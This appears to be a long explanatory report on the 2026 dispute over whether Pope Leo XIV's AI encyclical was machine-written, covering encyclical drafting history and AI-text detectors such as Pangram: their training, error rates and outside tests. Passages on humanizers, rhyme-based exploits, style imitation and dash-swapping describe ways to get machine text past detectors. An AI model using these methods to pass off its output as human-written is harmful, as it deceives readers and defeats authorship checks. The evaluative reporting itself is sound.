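# The July 2026 human-authorship certificate for Pope Leo XIV's writings and the dispute over who wrote his encyclical on AI

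## What was certified in July 2026, and the background to it

Proudly Human (2026), an Australian company that certifies works as made by people, announced on 21 July that it had verified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of speeches and writings by Pope Leo XIV, as human-authored. The certificate does not cover *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine or morals) on artificial intelligence. The company mentioned the encyclical three times in its announcement, once as context and twice in quotations. Two months before the announcement, analysts using AI-detection software had called parts of the encyclical machine-written, and some outlets reported the certificate as proof that people had written it.

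The mix-up was easier to make because both texts came out in the same week of May 2026, under the same pope's name and largely on the same subject.

### The encyclical and the collection

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical on capital and labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican published the text, which is about 42,300 words long, on 25 May. The new encyclical begins with two chapters on the Church's social doctrine, followed by one on AI, one on truth, work and freedom, and one on war and peace.

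In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one plan built a tower to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gave each family its own stretch of the ruined wall to rebuild. Leo wants AI to be developed the way the wall was, with the work and the power spread among many people. He writes that technology is "never neutral" because it takes on the character of whoever devises, finances, regulates and uses it. Today, he says, its main drivers are private companies with more resources than many governments. He does not reject AI, and he says that technology is not inherently evil.

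Leo presented the text himself in the Vatican's Synod Hall, where he called for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the logics that make it an instrument of domination. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), from the Vatican department called the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists the other speakers as Cardinals Pietro Parolin, Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny, the theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Rowlands later wrote that some people welcomed Anthropic's presence as a sign of serious engagement, while others saw it as naivety about corporate capture. According to Francis Rocca's report in the National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), Olah told the pope that researchers find internal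 states in AI models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief. But the encyclical denies that such systems understand what they produce.

*Maps of Hope* is a much smaller project. According to Australian Catholic University's *ACU launches landmark book exploring Pope Leo XIV’s reflections*, Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça suggested in Rome in late 2025 that the university gather the pope's early reflections on education and AI into one volume. Tolentino heads the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which collaborated on the book. The university launched the book at its Rome campus on 28 May and offers the digital edition free.

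The book contains ten papal texts, six on education and four on AI. The longest is *Drawing New Maps of Hope*, an apostolic letter from October 2025 that gave the collection its title. The rest are homilies, addresses and messages, including a homily at a Mass for students and a message for the World Day of Social Communications. None is an extract from the encyclical.

*Maps of Hope* (Leo XIV, 2026) also includes work by four other writers. Tolentino wrote the foreword, the university's vice-chancellor, Zlatko Skrbis, wrote the introduction, and two of its scholars, Ormond Rush and Xavier Symons, wrote an essay each. Judging by the contents list, the papal texts fill roughly 80 of about 137 pages. Cardinal Parolin signed one of them, a message to the 2025 AI for Good Summit. A human-authorship label on this book therefore covers the work of several people besides the pope, and it doesn't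 establish how much of the papal material Leo wrote himself. Uncertainty about how much popes write themselves is long-standing, and it is greater for encyclicals.

### How an encyclical gets written

Popes have long had help writing encyclicals, and neither of two accounts of how *Rerum novarum* was written credits Leo XIII with the first draft. John Allen's *On landmark anniversary, spare a thought for Church's anonymous actors* (Crux, 2021) credits the base draft to Cardinal Tommaso Zigliara, a Dominican friend of the pope, and lists Matteo Liberatore only among the influences. The Jesuit Federico Lombardi gives Liberatore the central role. Lombardi's account is probably safer because he relies mainly on a 1957 edition of the preparatory drafts, as La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *La Rerum novarum e il ruolo di padre Liberatore* (2025) explains.

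In *The Drafting of Quadragesimo Anno*, the German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Bruening (1985) described drafting the 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo anno*, a job his superior general gave him in strict secrecy. He met Pius XI once during the work, and the only remark he could remember exactly was that he had a poor typewriter. The draft went through eight revisions, and three Latinists in turn smoothed his rough Latin. The pope contributed a note on fascism, handwritten in Italian. Apart from a few lines, the teaching part of the encyclical was entirely von Nell-Bruening's own. He was writing from memory some forty years later, having destroyed his papers to keep them from the Gestapo, so his account needs some caution. But he was hardly boasting, since he called the procedure "frighteningly irresponsible".

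Historians have better evidence for Pius XII, who issued 41 encyclicals between 1939 and 1958 and whose papers are now open. In *La ‘fabbrica’ delle encicliche*, Alejandro Mario Dieguez (2024) used the Vatican archives to reconstruct how they were written. Once the pope had chosen a subject, his officials usually commissioned a draft in secret from experts or a Vatican department. The draft went to Antonio Bacci, the pope's chief Latinist, who did much more than translate. Bacci complained that a Jesuit's draft of *Mystici Corporis* read like a theological treatise and asked to recast it. The pope agreed, provided that Bacci kept its theological richness. At least five sets of proofs then passed between Bacci and the pope, with up to ten copies of a set going to revisers. Pius XII read the proofs closely, and on one he questioned the use of the word *igitur* ("therefore") in a sentence.

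Dieguez also mentions a priest in the Secretariat of State who supplied many of the ideas for Pius XII's frequent speeches. Outside help therefore extended beyond encyclicals, which matters for a collection like *Maps of Hope*.

John Paul II took a larger part in the writing. *The Writing of “Sollicitudo Rei Socialis”*, by Roberto Suro in Crisis Magazine, draws on three anonymous people who had handled the text to reconstruct how that 1987 encyclical was written. The pope began with a scheme, longer than an outline and shorter than a draft. After the heads of other Vatican offices had commented, the commission for justice and peace turned it into a first draft, and several more rounds of comment followed. John Paul wrote a good deal by hand, in Polish. The Secretariat of State took over late in the year, and passages on terrorism and international debt were added near the end. The encyclical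 is dated 30 December 1987, but no final text existed on that date. Suro notes that the Vatican has always officially described encyclicals as the sole work of popes.

Outsiders' knowledge of how *Magnifica Humanitas* was written is incomplete, but it fits this pattern. LifeSiteNews' *Pope Leo's encyclical on AI will soon be reviewed by Cardinal Fernández* relayed an Italian newspaper report of 31 January 2026 that unnamed authors had just delivered a second draft. Czerny's office, Fernández's office and the Secretariat of State were to examine it in that order before the pope received the definitive version to sign. *To Dwell in Possibility* (Spadaro and Jacobson, 2026), an interview with the Jesuit theologian and papal adviser Antonio Spadaro, describes the general process. Spadaro called an encyclical a pope's act of teaching and "the fruit of a long, collegial labour", which draws on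 the pope's own reflections, the work of Vatican departments, and consultations with theologians, jurists and scientists. He added that AI engineers were among those consulted for this one.

The Vatican-watcher Andrea Gagliarducci doubts the word "collegial". Philip Lawler, writing as pflawler in *Infighting in the Roman Curia?*, summarised Gagliarducci's view that experts wrote the encyclical and that the Vatican guarded it so closely that the Office of Latin Letters received it only on publication. Lawler thought there was abundant evidence of this secrecy. The accounts conflict less than they seem, since three offices can review a text without other offices seeing it. None of the accounts names the people who wrote the drafts.

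It is also unclear what language they wrote in. Rocca reported in the National Catholic Register that when reporters asked whether English had come first, an official replied that there was "no original" version. Rocca found this puzzling until he considered that people of many nationalities contribute to such documents. In Bacci's day the first manuscript was normally in Latin. *Magnifica Humanitas* came out in Arabic, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. InfoVaticana's *The first encyclical without a Latin version reveals a profound transformation* (2026) called it the first encyclical in modern times to appear without an official Latin edition. Spadaro and Jacobson attribute this to a recent change in Vatican rules.

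Specialists still treat the Latin version as the reference text for settling questions of interpretation. According to InfoVaticana's *The Latin translation of Magnifica humanitas* (2026), translators were still working on it on 2 June and did not expect to finish before the end of the summer, partly because they had to coin terms for modern technology. The article also repeated speculation from the German site Katholisch.de that the Vatican had used AI tools somewhere in the editorial process, given how fast the modern-language versions appeared. Speed is weak evidence, because translators can start work long before publication. Still, the possibility complicates any test of the English text, because some or all of its sentences may be a translator's and nobody outside the Vatican can say which.

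### "Written by the pope" and "written by humans"

Because many people can work on an encyclical, the statement that the pope wrote it can mean several things. It may mean that he issued it, signing the text and giving it his authority, whoever drafted it. By that standard *Quadragesimo anno* belongs entirely to Pius XI, and von Nell-Bruening agreed. He insisted that readers should go by the wording of an official document and not by what its drafter had in mind. It may also mean that the pope chose the themes and controlled the revisions, as John Paul II did in 1987. Leo has claimed something of this kind. Aleteia's *“Magnifica humanitas nació de la escucha”, declaró León XIV* (2026) reported that he said at the launch that the encyclical was born of listening to scientists, politicians, parents and teachers, and that he had chosen the strong word "disarm" deliberately. Or it may mean that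 he composed the sentences, which is true of at most some passages in most of the encyclicals described above.

"Written by humans" is just as open to interpretation. On a strict reading, people composed every sentence without generative AI, software that produces new text on request. On a looser reading, a person could supply the argument and have a language model (the program behind chatbots such as Claude) tidy the prose. On a still looser one, a person could read and approve a paragraph that a model produced, then put their name to it. A human-authorship certificate is a label stating that a work meets the certifier's own limits on the use of generative AI, so its meaning depends on those limits.

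The two questions are largely separate. A papal speech written entirely by a cardinal's secretary would be human-written, even though the pope did not compose it. If an aide pasted a chatbot's paragraph into an encyclical and the pope signed it, that paragraph would be papal teaching with no human author. The pope might not know, because a pope who receives the definitive text after several offices have worked on it has no obvious way to tell how each paragraph was written.

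### What an AI detector measures

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Developers train it on examples of both. It relies on the wording alone, without drafts, notes or editing histories, and it cannot distinguish a pope's prose from a ghostwriter's. The result is usually a score or a label. Many detectors divide a long document into segments and give a result for each.

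Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI. Suppose priests write 1,000 homilies without any software and a detector labels 10 of them as AI. Its false positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A false negative is an AI-written text that the detector labels as human. If a language model produces 200 homilies and 30 of them pass as human, the false negative rate is 30 in 200, or 15%. These figures are invented; the rates of real detectors come later. Makers can usually reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by changing the score at which the software applies the AI label.

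The chance that a flagged text was written by a human depends on both of these rates and on how common AI writing is in the sample. Among the 1,000 human homilies and 200 machine-written ones, the detector flags 10 human homilies and 170 machine-written ones, so about 6% of its flags are wrong. If the sample had only 20 machine-written homilies, then at the same error rates the detector would flag 17 of them and the same 10 human ones, and 37% of its flags would be wrong.

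Both definitions assume that each text has one kind of author, but much current writing has both. In AI-assisted text, a person writes a draft and a language model then rewords or extends it, or the reverse. A detector that can only label text "human" or "AI" has no correct label for this writing, and whether a given label is an error depends on how much rewording counts as writing. For example, if a theologian drafted a paragraph in Italian and a language model translated it into English, the label "AI" would be accurate for the English wording but wrong about where the argument came from.

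## How AI detectors came to be trusted, 2023 to early 2026

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 AI detectors and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable" (*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, 2023). Nine researchers supplied six English documents each, 54 in all. Each wrote one in English and one in another language, such as Czech or Latvian, which was then translated into English with Google Translate or DeepL. ChatGPT generated the other four, of which the researchers left two unchanged, edited one by hand and put one through a paraphrasing tool. They kept the human texts off the internet and out of email so that no language model could have been trained on them.

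No detector reached 80% accuracy. The best, from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin, gave a clear and correct verdict on 41 of the 54 documents. On average, the tools were clearly right about 94% of the texts people had written in English, about two-thirds of the unedited ChatGPT texts, 30% of the hand-edited ones and 15% of the paraphrased ones. They therefore erred mostly by failing to identify AI text.

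The translated texts were an exception. People had written them, but the share of clear and correct verdicts dropped from 94% to 69%. One tool, Check for AI, gave its lowest risk rating to all nine English originals and to none of the nine translations, although it put seven of the translations in the next-lowest band. Weber-Wulff and colleagues inferred that machine translation leaves traces of AI in human-written text, which would complicate testing the English version of a Vatican document.

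### Why formal prose looked machine-written

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run a finished text through a model and record the probability of each word that actually came next. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words in the text. The perplexity would be 4 if every word had a probability of one in four, and 100 if every word had a probability of one in a hundred. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so their prose has low perplexity, and these detectors labeled any text below a chosen level as AI-written. The original version of GPTZero, an early commercial detector, also measured how much perplexity varied within a text.

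Perplexity methods can mistake human writing for AI because people write predictable prose too. The problem is worst with famous texts that the model has already seen. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that these methods fail on the Declaration of Independence because it is in the models' training data. Writers with a small vocabulary are also more likely to be misjudged. Pangram cites a 2023 Stanford paper in which several detectors unanimously labelled one in five essays by non-native English writers as AI. An encyclical would be a poor candidate for this method because it repeats fixed doctrinal phrases and quotes Scripture at length.

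Not all formal writing causes the problem. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports tests of several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which both rely on how predictable the text is, classified 99.96% and 97.03% of them correctly.

### How Pangram is trained and how it scores a text

Pangram, the detector that analysts mostly used on the encyclical, is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It does not measure perplexity. Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs described the training in their 2024 report, and later versions of Pangram still use the same basic method.

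The company began with about 28 million documents that people had written in 2021 or earlier, and set four million of them aside for testing. More than half were product and business reviews and a quarter were books. The rest were mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, news, stories, and questions and answers.

For each human text in the training set, a language model then wrote a counterpart, which the company calls a synthetic mirror, on the same subject and at about the same length. For a student essay, the developers would ask the model for a title that suited the essay, and then for an essay with that title. Sometimes they gave the model the opening sentences of the original and asked it to continue, which also made the style more similar. They removed obvious giveaways, such as an opening line in which the chatbot announces the essay. The mirrors make the network rely mostly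 on the manner of writing, because it can no longer classify texts by subject, for example by learning that human texts tend to be about restaurants and machine texts about climate policy.

The first round of training used about 360,000 examples. Adding more at random hardly helped, because most texts are easy to classify. So the developers ran the network over the rest of the human texts and collected the ones it wrongly labelled as AI. They had a language model write mirrors of those, added both sets to the training data and trained the network again, repeating the cycle until the results stopped improving. This method, called hard negative mining, cut the average false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on texts that the network had not trained on. The rate for Wikipedia articles fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

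The developers also bias the software towards labelling text as human. During training, they penalize the network more for flagging a person's text than for missing a machine's, and they then adjust its scores in the same direction. According to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation for its January 2026 version, these measures make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative.

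The network can read only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the software cuts a long document into overlapping windows of a fixed size and scores each one. It then makes a second pass with smaller windows wherever the scores are uncertain or conflict between neighbouring windows. Finally, it joins consecutive sentences with similar scores into segments and labels each segment. Emi and colleagues give the resolution as roughly 75 words, so one machine-written sentence in a human paragraph will not show up on its own. Pangram announced in December 2025 that its software classifies each segment in the context of the longer document, so a paragraph may get a different label if pasted in alone.

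The same announcement introduced four labels in place of a simple choice between human and AI. Each corresponds to a range of scores between 0 and 1, which Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, set out in the documentation for the version current when the encyclical appeared:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted |
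| 0.75 and above | AI |

A segment's score estimates how much a language model contributed to it, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the segment was machine-written. The software reports its confidence separately, as high, medium or low. A percentage for a whole book is usually the share of its segments that the software flagged. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), for instance, counts every segment with any label other than human and treats a book as having substantial AI text only when these exceed 25%.

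The software provides no explanation for its results. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, called the detector essentially a black box.

### The claim of one error in 10,000

Pangram's best-known figure is a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) gave this as an overall average and listed the rates for different kinds of text: 0.003% for books, 0.07% for Spanish Wikipedia and 0.23% for recipes, with no false positives on political speeches or transcripts from Congress. The list has no category for religious writing.

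The company measures these rates on old texts kept out of training, on smaller sets that staff have picked and read themselves, and on a few dozen hard cases. Emi explained that it needs the smaller sets because an early version did very well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on ones that staff had collected by hand. The downloaded human articles contained oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the network had learned to look for those. The company also refuses to release any version that labels the Declaration of Independence as AI, so a correct verdict on that text is no evidence about formal prose in general.

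The one in 10,000 figure refers to the share of human-written passages that Pangram labels as AI. People often misread it as the chance that a person wrote a passage Pangram has flagged, as the blogger veryfineprint did in *Scanning for Pangram errors*.

The false positive rate also varies with the version and the mix of test texts. Across the 12 sets of human writing that Masrour and colleagues list for the May 2026 version, the average rate, weighted by size, is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Poetry accounts for about a third of the errors, but even academic writing (0.02%) and news (0.03%) had rates above 1 in 10,000. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000, for the next version. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company says this is 14 times fewer false positives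 than before, which would put the previous version at about 1 in 1,700. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore somewhat understated the false positive rate of the software that people ran on the encyclical in May, though all of these rates are low.

The software is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long text. A document of 42,300 words, the length of *Magnifica Humanitas*, would make about 118 segments of average size. At 1 error in 10,000 segments, the chance of at least one false flag is about 1.2%. At 1 in 2,500, it is 4.6%. Errors in the same document probably aren't independent, because a habit of style that misleads the software in one paragraph is likely to recur in the next. Several false flags in one document are therefore probably more likely than they would be if errors were independent. The published rates don't show how often this happens, since they come mostly from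 separate documents by many different writers.

### What outside tests found

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared detectors with human readers. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, all under 1,000 words, and had language models write 150 more with the same titles. The machine articles came in five batches of 30, meant to be progressively harder to spot. For the last batch, they told the model to make its prose seem human.

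Four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing did about as well as chance. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as machine-written, and they were confident in their answers. They were misled by fancy words and a neutral tone, both of which are common in encyclicals. Five readers who used language models heavily for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They relied on words and patterns that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and vaguely optimistic endings. Individually they were less reliable. One caught only 5 of the 30 articles by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 in the last batch. Another labeled 9 of the 30 human articles in one round as machine-written.

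Pangram nearly matched the vote, detecting 98% of the machine articles and wrongly flagging three of the 150 human ones. GPTZero detected 85% and wrongly flagged one. Later versions of Pangram score 100% on these articles, but Emi and colleagues warn against trusting results on a public benchmark because developers can train on it. Russell has since co-written the *Pangram 4 Technical Report*.

The University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a larger audit in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half came from novels and the rest from news, blogs, reviews and résumés. Four language models wrote counterparts to every passage. The main results show almost no errors for Pangram, but they are a best case because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each detector and genre that worked best on the texts they were testing.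 Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which no ordinary user would know.

Their results at fixed cut-offs are closer to normal use. With the cut-off at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model that wrote them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 reduced the misses to between 0.5% and 1.4%, but Pangram then flagged 0.1% of the human passages. Other detectors did worse, so Pangram's record is little evidence of their accuracy. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by one Claude model at the 0.5 cut-off, and an older open-source detector labelled 95% of the human passages as AI.

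Pangram may have done so well on old texts because it had memorised them. If it had trained on most published books, it could recognise those and label everything else as AI. To test this, veryfineprint bought and scanned 45 old books that had no digital edition, then submitted the text, nearly 2.9 million words. Pangram divided it into 8,029 segments and flagged four as AI. All four came from the text-recognition software, itself an AI product, which had invented tables on blank pages. This is good evidence against plain memorisation, although the test covered old printed books and not church documents.

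Several teams published further tests in 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. The research group Epoch AI took 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and ran them through the Pangram version on sale when the encyclical came out. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used scientific abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested the newer Pangram 4 on web pages from an earlier control period.

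| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 3 |
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off 0.5 | 1,992 passages | 0 |
| veryfineprint, without the scanning errors | 8,025 segments | 0 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 5,000 abstracts | 1 |
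| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 |

Most of these samples are too small to confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors in n texts, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is about 1 in 660 for Jabarian and Imas and about 1 in 2,700 for the scanned books. Only the sample of web pages is large enough to give a rate close to the company's, and that sample was used to test a later version of the detector. Still, all but the earliest and smallest tests found low error rates, and their results are far better than anything from 2023.

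Pangram's reputation rose as a result. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the newsletter platform Substack had made a deal with the company to let readers scan posts for AI writing. By the time the encyclical appeared, people were citing Pangram's results as evidence that prize-winning stories, newspaper columns and academic papers contained AI writing.

### Machine-written text that passes as human

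The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* explains why a detector's misses are harder to measure than its false alarms. Researchers can be sure that a human wrote a text from 2015, so they can count false alarms on real writing. To count misses, they have to generate the machine text themselves, so their results cover only the methods they thought to try.

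In Epoch AI's tests, Pangram caught all 297 passages that three leading models wrote from simple requests, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. When the same models read five passages by an author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 30 of 297. The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, where a quarter of the imitations went undetected, compared with 1% in fiction. GPTZero missed 32 of the same imitations, and OriginalityAI missed 53. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that further training on one author's books hides a model's usual style even better.

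People can deliberately fool the software. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in 2026 that Pangram tended to label machine text as human if it rhymed or repeated itself. By exploiting this weakness, its reporter got a human label for 86% of 588 samples, so the figure doesn't show how often Pangram misses machine text in ordinary use. The reporter was still fairly impressed, but also found that slightly changing the word order of a short passage could reverse the verdict.

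Evidence is mixed on "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to avoid detection. Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages that Jabarian and Imas put through one such program. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts remained detectable after humanizing.

Detectors can also miss text from new models. When Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, it acknowledged that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human in the preceding weeks. A "human" label is therefore weaker evidence than an "AI" label, particularly for a text written and scanned that spring.

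### Kinds of writing that the tests leave out

None of these evaluations used encyclicals or similar texts. The closest is *Is Pangram useful?* (2026), an unsigned test on English translations of commentaries by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Its author chose them because the prose is rigid and predictable. Pangram flagged 13 of 271 passages averaging 36 words (4.8%), but only 1 of 150 averaging 94 words. The short passages are below Pangram's 75-word minimum, so they are weak evidence against the detector. One error in 150 is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%.

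Institutional prose misleads some detectors but not others. In a small test, the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, ran several detectors on its own older announcements and newsletters. For one item from December 2020, The Decoder's table shows scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 18% and 96%.

Pangram's own experiment with email suggests that its software makes more errors on genres missing from its training data. Emi and Spero excluded all email from that data, then tested the software on messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as AI-written, about 80 times the advertised average. After they added most of the Enron messages to the training data, it made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back. The experiment used a 2024 version, but the software might also wrongly flag church documents at an above-average rate if they are rare in its training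 data.

Also, no one tested a text that several people had drafted and officials had then revised. Most of the encyclicals whose drafting historians have reconstructed were written this way. Wikipedia articles also have many authors, and their rates in Emi's list, from 0.016% in English to 0.08% in Arabic, are among the higher ones. The comparison is loose, because Wikipedia editors don't work towards a single solemn voice.

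Pangram's documentation treats translations in two ways. Emi and colleagues include translation in their definition of light AI assistance, but they also class academic writing that had gone through Google Translate as human, so any flag on it counts as an error. Pangram flagged only one of those 600 texts. This is a great improvement on the tools of 2023, but the test covers one kind of writing and one translation program. Chatbots can now translate too, and they may leave more of their own phrasing in the text.

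Two of the 2026 studies tested AI-assisted text but counted opposite results as errors. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* used language models to rewrite human-written abstracts, and counted every rewrite that passed as fully human as a miss. Pangram's miss rate ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used lightly edited abstracts, treated them as human work, and counted every flag as a potential false accusation. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them. Pangram therefore flagged more than half of the altered abstracts in both studies, but researchers criticised it for missing AI use in the first and for flagging human work in the second.

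Intermediate labels, which indicate partial AI use, are also less reliable than the plain AI label, which indicates that a passage is entirely machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the AI label, but Pangram's rate was much higher when the label "mixed" also counted as a flag.

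The last gap is human writing since 2022, which includes everything Leo has published as pope. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Much of the increase is probably real AI use, but some could be error if scientists have picked up phrases from chatbots, and nobody can separate the two without knowing how each abstract was written. A second detector doesn't settle the question, because detectors can disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study with Pangram staff among its authors, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 recent articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. Weber-Wulff and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by writing the test texts themselves, but that gave them only nine documents in English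 and nine translations.

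## April and May 2026: the detector results on the pope's posts and encyclical

In April 2026, a month before the encyclical came out, Pangram's browser extension flagged a number of posts on the pope's official X account as AI-generated, and Wired reported it. Dellinger (2026), in *Vatican Uses AI-Detector to Show AI Bros Pope's Anti-AI Encyclical Isn’t AI-Generated*, attributes part of Pangram's prominence to X, where any user can tag the company under a post and get a verdict. The July certificate covers *Maps of Hope*, so the headline of that Gizmodo article is wrong to name the encyclical.

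The flags on the posts are weak evidence because a standard X post holds at most 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, and Pangram's minimum is 75 words. Some accounts can publish longer posts, and a flag on one of those would be stronger evidence. But even a correct flag would reveal little about the encyclical, because the people who write a pope's posts may not be the ones who draft his encyclicals.

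On 26 May, the day after the encyclical was published, the blogger Linch Zhang argued in *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* that people at the Vatican had written significant parts of it with AI, most likely Anthropic's Claude. Zhang posted the analysis on Substack and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study the risks of AI. Zhang is not a practising Catholic but had looked forward to reading the encyclical, and had stayed up past 4:30 in the morning in California to hear the announcement.

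Zhang regularly reads AI-generated text for work, and some lines of the encyclical seemed to Zhang too smooth and too often grouped in threes. These included the passage in which Leo writes that technology is never neutral, one of the encyclical's central claims. Zhang conceded that such impressions can be wrong and that readers shouldn't accept them on authority, and so looked for features to count.

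### Dashes, "genuinely" and groups of three

Zhang counted three stylistic features that language models use more often than most people do: the em-dash (—), the word "genuinely", and the tricolon, a series of three parallel words, phrases or clauses.

*Magnifica Humanitas* contains 127 em-dashes. Zhang found none in the three most recent encyclicals by Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, but the English editions of Francis's encyclicals use the shorter en-dash (–). Zhang recommended counting the two together, because the choice between them may only be house style, and people who want to hide AI writing often swap one for the other.

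Raw counts also ignore length. Source Library's *Did an AI Write the Pope's AI Encyclical?* (2026), an AI-assisted research note from a digital library, gives the rate of dashes in several encyclicals. Dividing Zhang's counts by those rates gives approximate lengths for Francis's three:

| Encyclical | Em-dashes | En-dashes | Approximate words | Dashes per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | 127 | 6 | 42,300 | 31 |
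| *Dilexit Nos* (2024) | 0 | 26 | 31,000 | 8 |
| *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) | 0 | 46 | 43,000 | 11 |
| *Laudato Si'* (2015) | 0 | 25 | 41,000 | 6 |

Relative to its length, *Magnifica Humanitas* has about three to five times as many dashes as Francis's encyclicals, or three to eight times as many without the dashes that Zhang attributed to citations and quotations. The difference is large, but much smaller than a count of 127 against zero.

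Zhang misjudged two of the lengths. *Fratelli Tutti* is almost exactly as long as *Magnifica Humanitas*, not 50% longer, as the post says. An encyclical 50% longer than Leo's would have about 63,000 words, while the longest on record, John Paul II's *Evangelium vitae*, has well over 48,000, according to The Pillar's *When popes kept it short*. *Dilexit Nos*, which Zhang described as similar in length to Leo's encyclical, is about a quarter shorter.

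Zhang also counted 26 em-dashes in *Lumen Fidei* (2013) and 12 en-dashes in *Laudate Deum* (2023), a much shorter document that is not formally an encyclical. Many of the dashes in *Lumen Fidei* set off the source of a quotation, such as the Second Vatican Council. Zhang said that language models almost never use dashes this way. Zhang did not notice any dashes used this way in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but did not check all 127.

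All five earlier documents came out under Francis, although Benedict XVI contributed to *Lumen Fidei*. The comparison therefore shows only that the new encyclical departs from the punctuation of one pontificate, not how unusual its dashes are among popes in general. Critics soon added other popes to the comparison.

The word "genuinely" is more specific to Claude. Zhang cited leaked instructions from Anthropic telling the model to avoid it, and noted that it appears 33 times in the company's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. *Magnifica Humanitas* uses "genuinely" nine times (2.1 per 10,000 words) and "genuine" or "genuinely" 22 times in total (5.2 per 10,000). *Dilexit Nos* never uses "genuinely" and uses "genuine" five times (1.6 per 10,000).

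If both encyclicals used "genuinely" at the same underlying rate, the chance that all nine uses would fall in the longer one is (42,300/73,300)⁹, or about 0.7%, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two texts. But the calculation treats each use as independent, and a drafter or translator who likes a word will repeat it.

The other encyclicals are harder to compare. Among those Zhang scanned, the highest counts were three for "genuinely" and ten for both words, but Zhang did not give their titles or lengths. An encyclical of about 14,000 words that used "genuinely" three times would match the rate in *Magnifica Humanitas*, and many older encyclicals are short.

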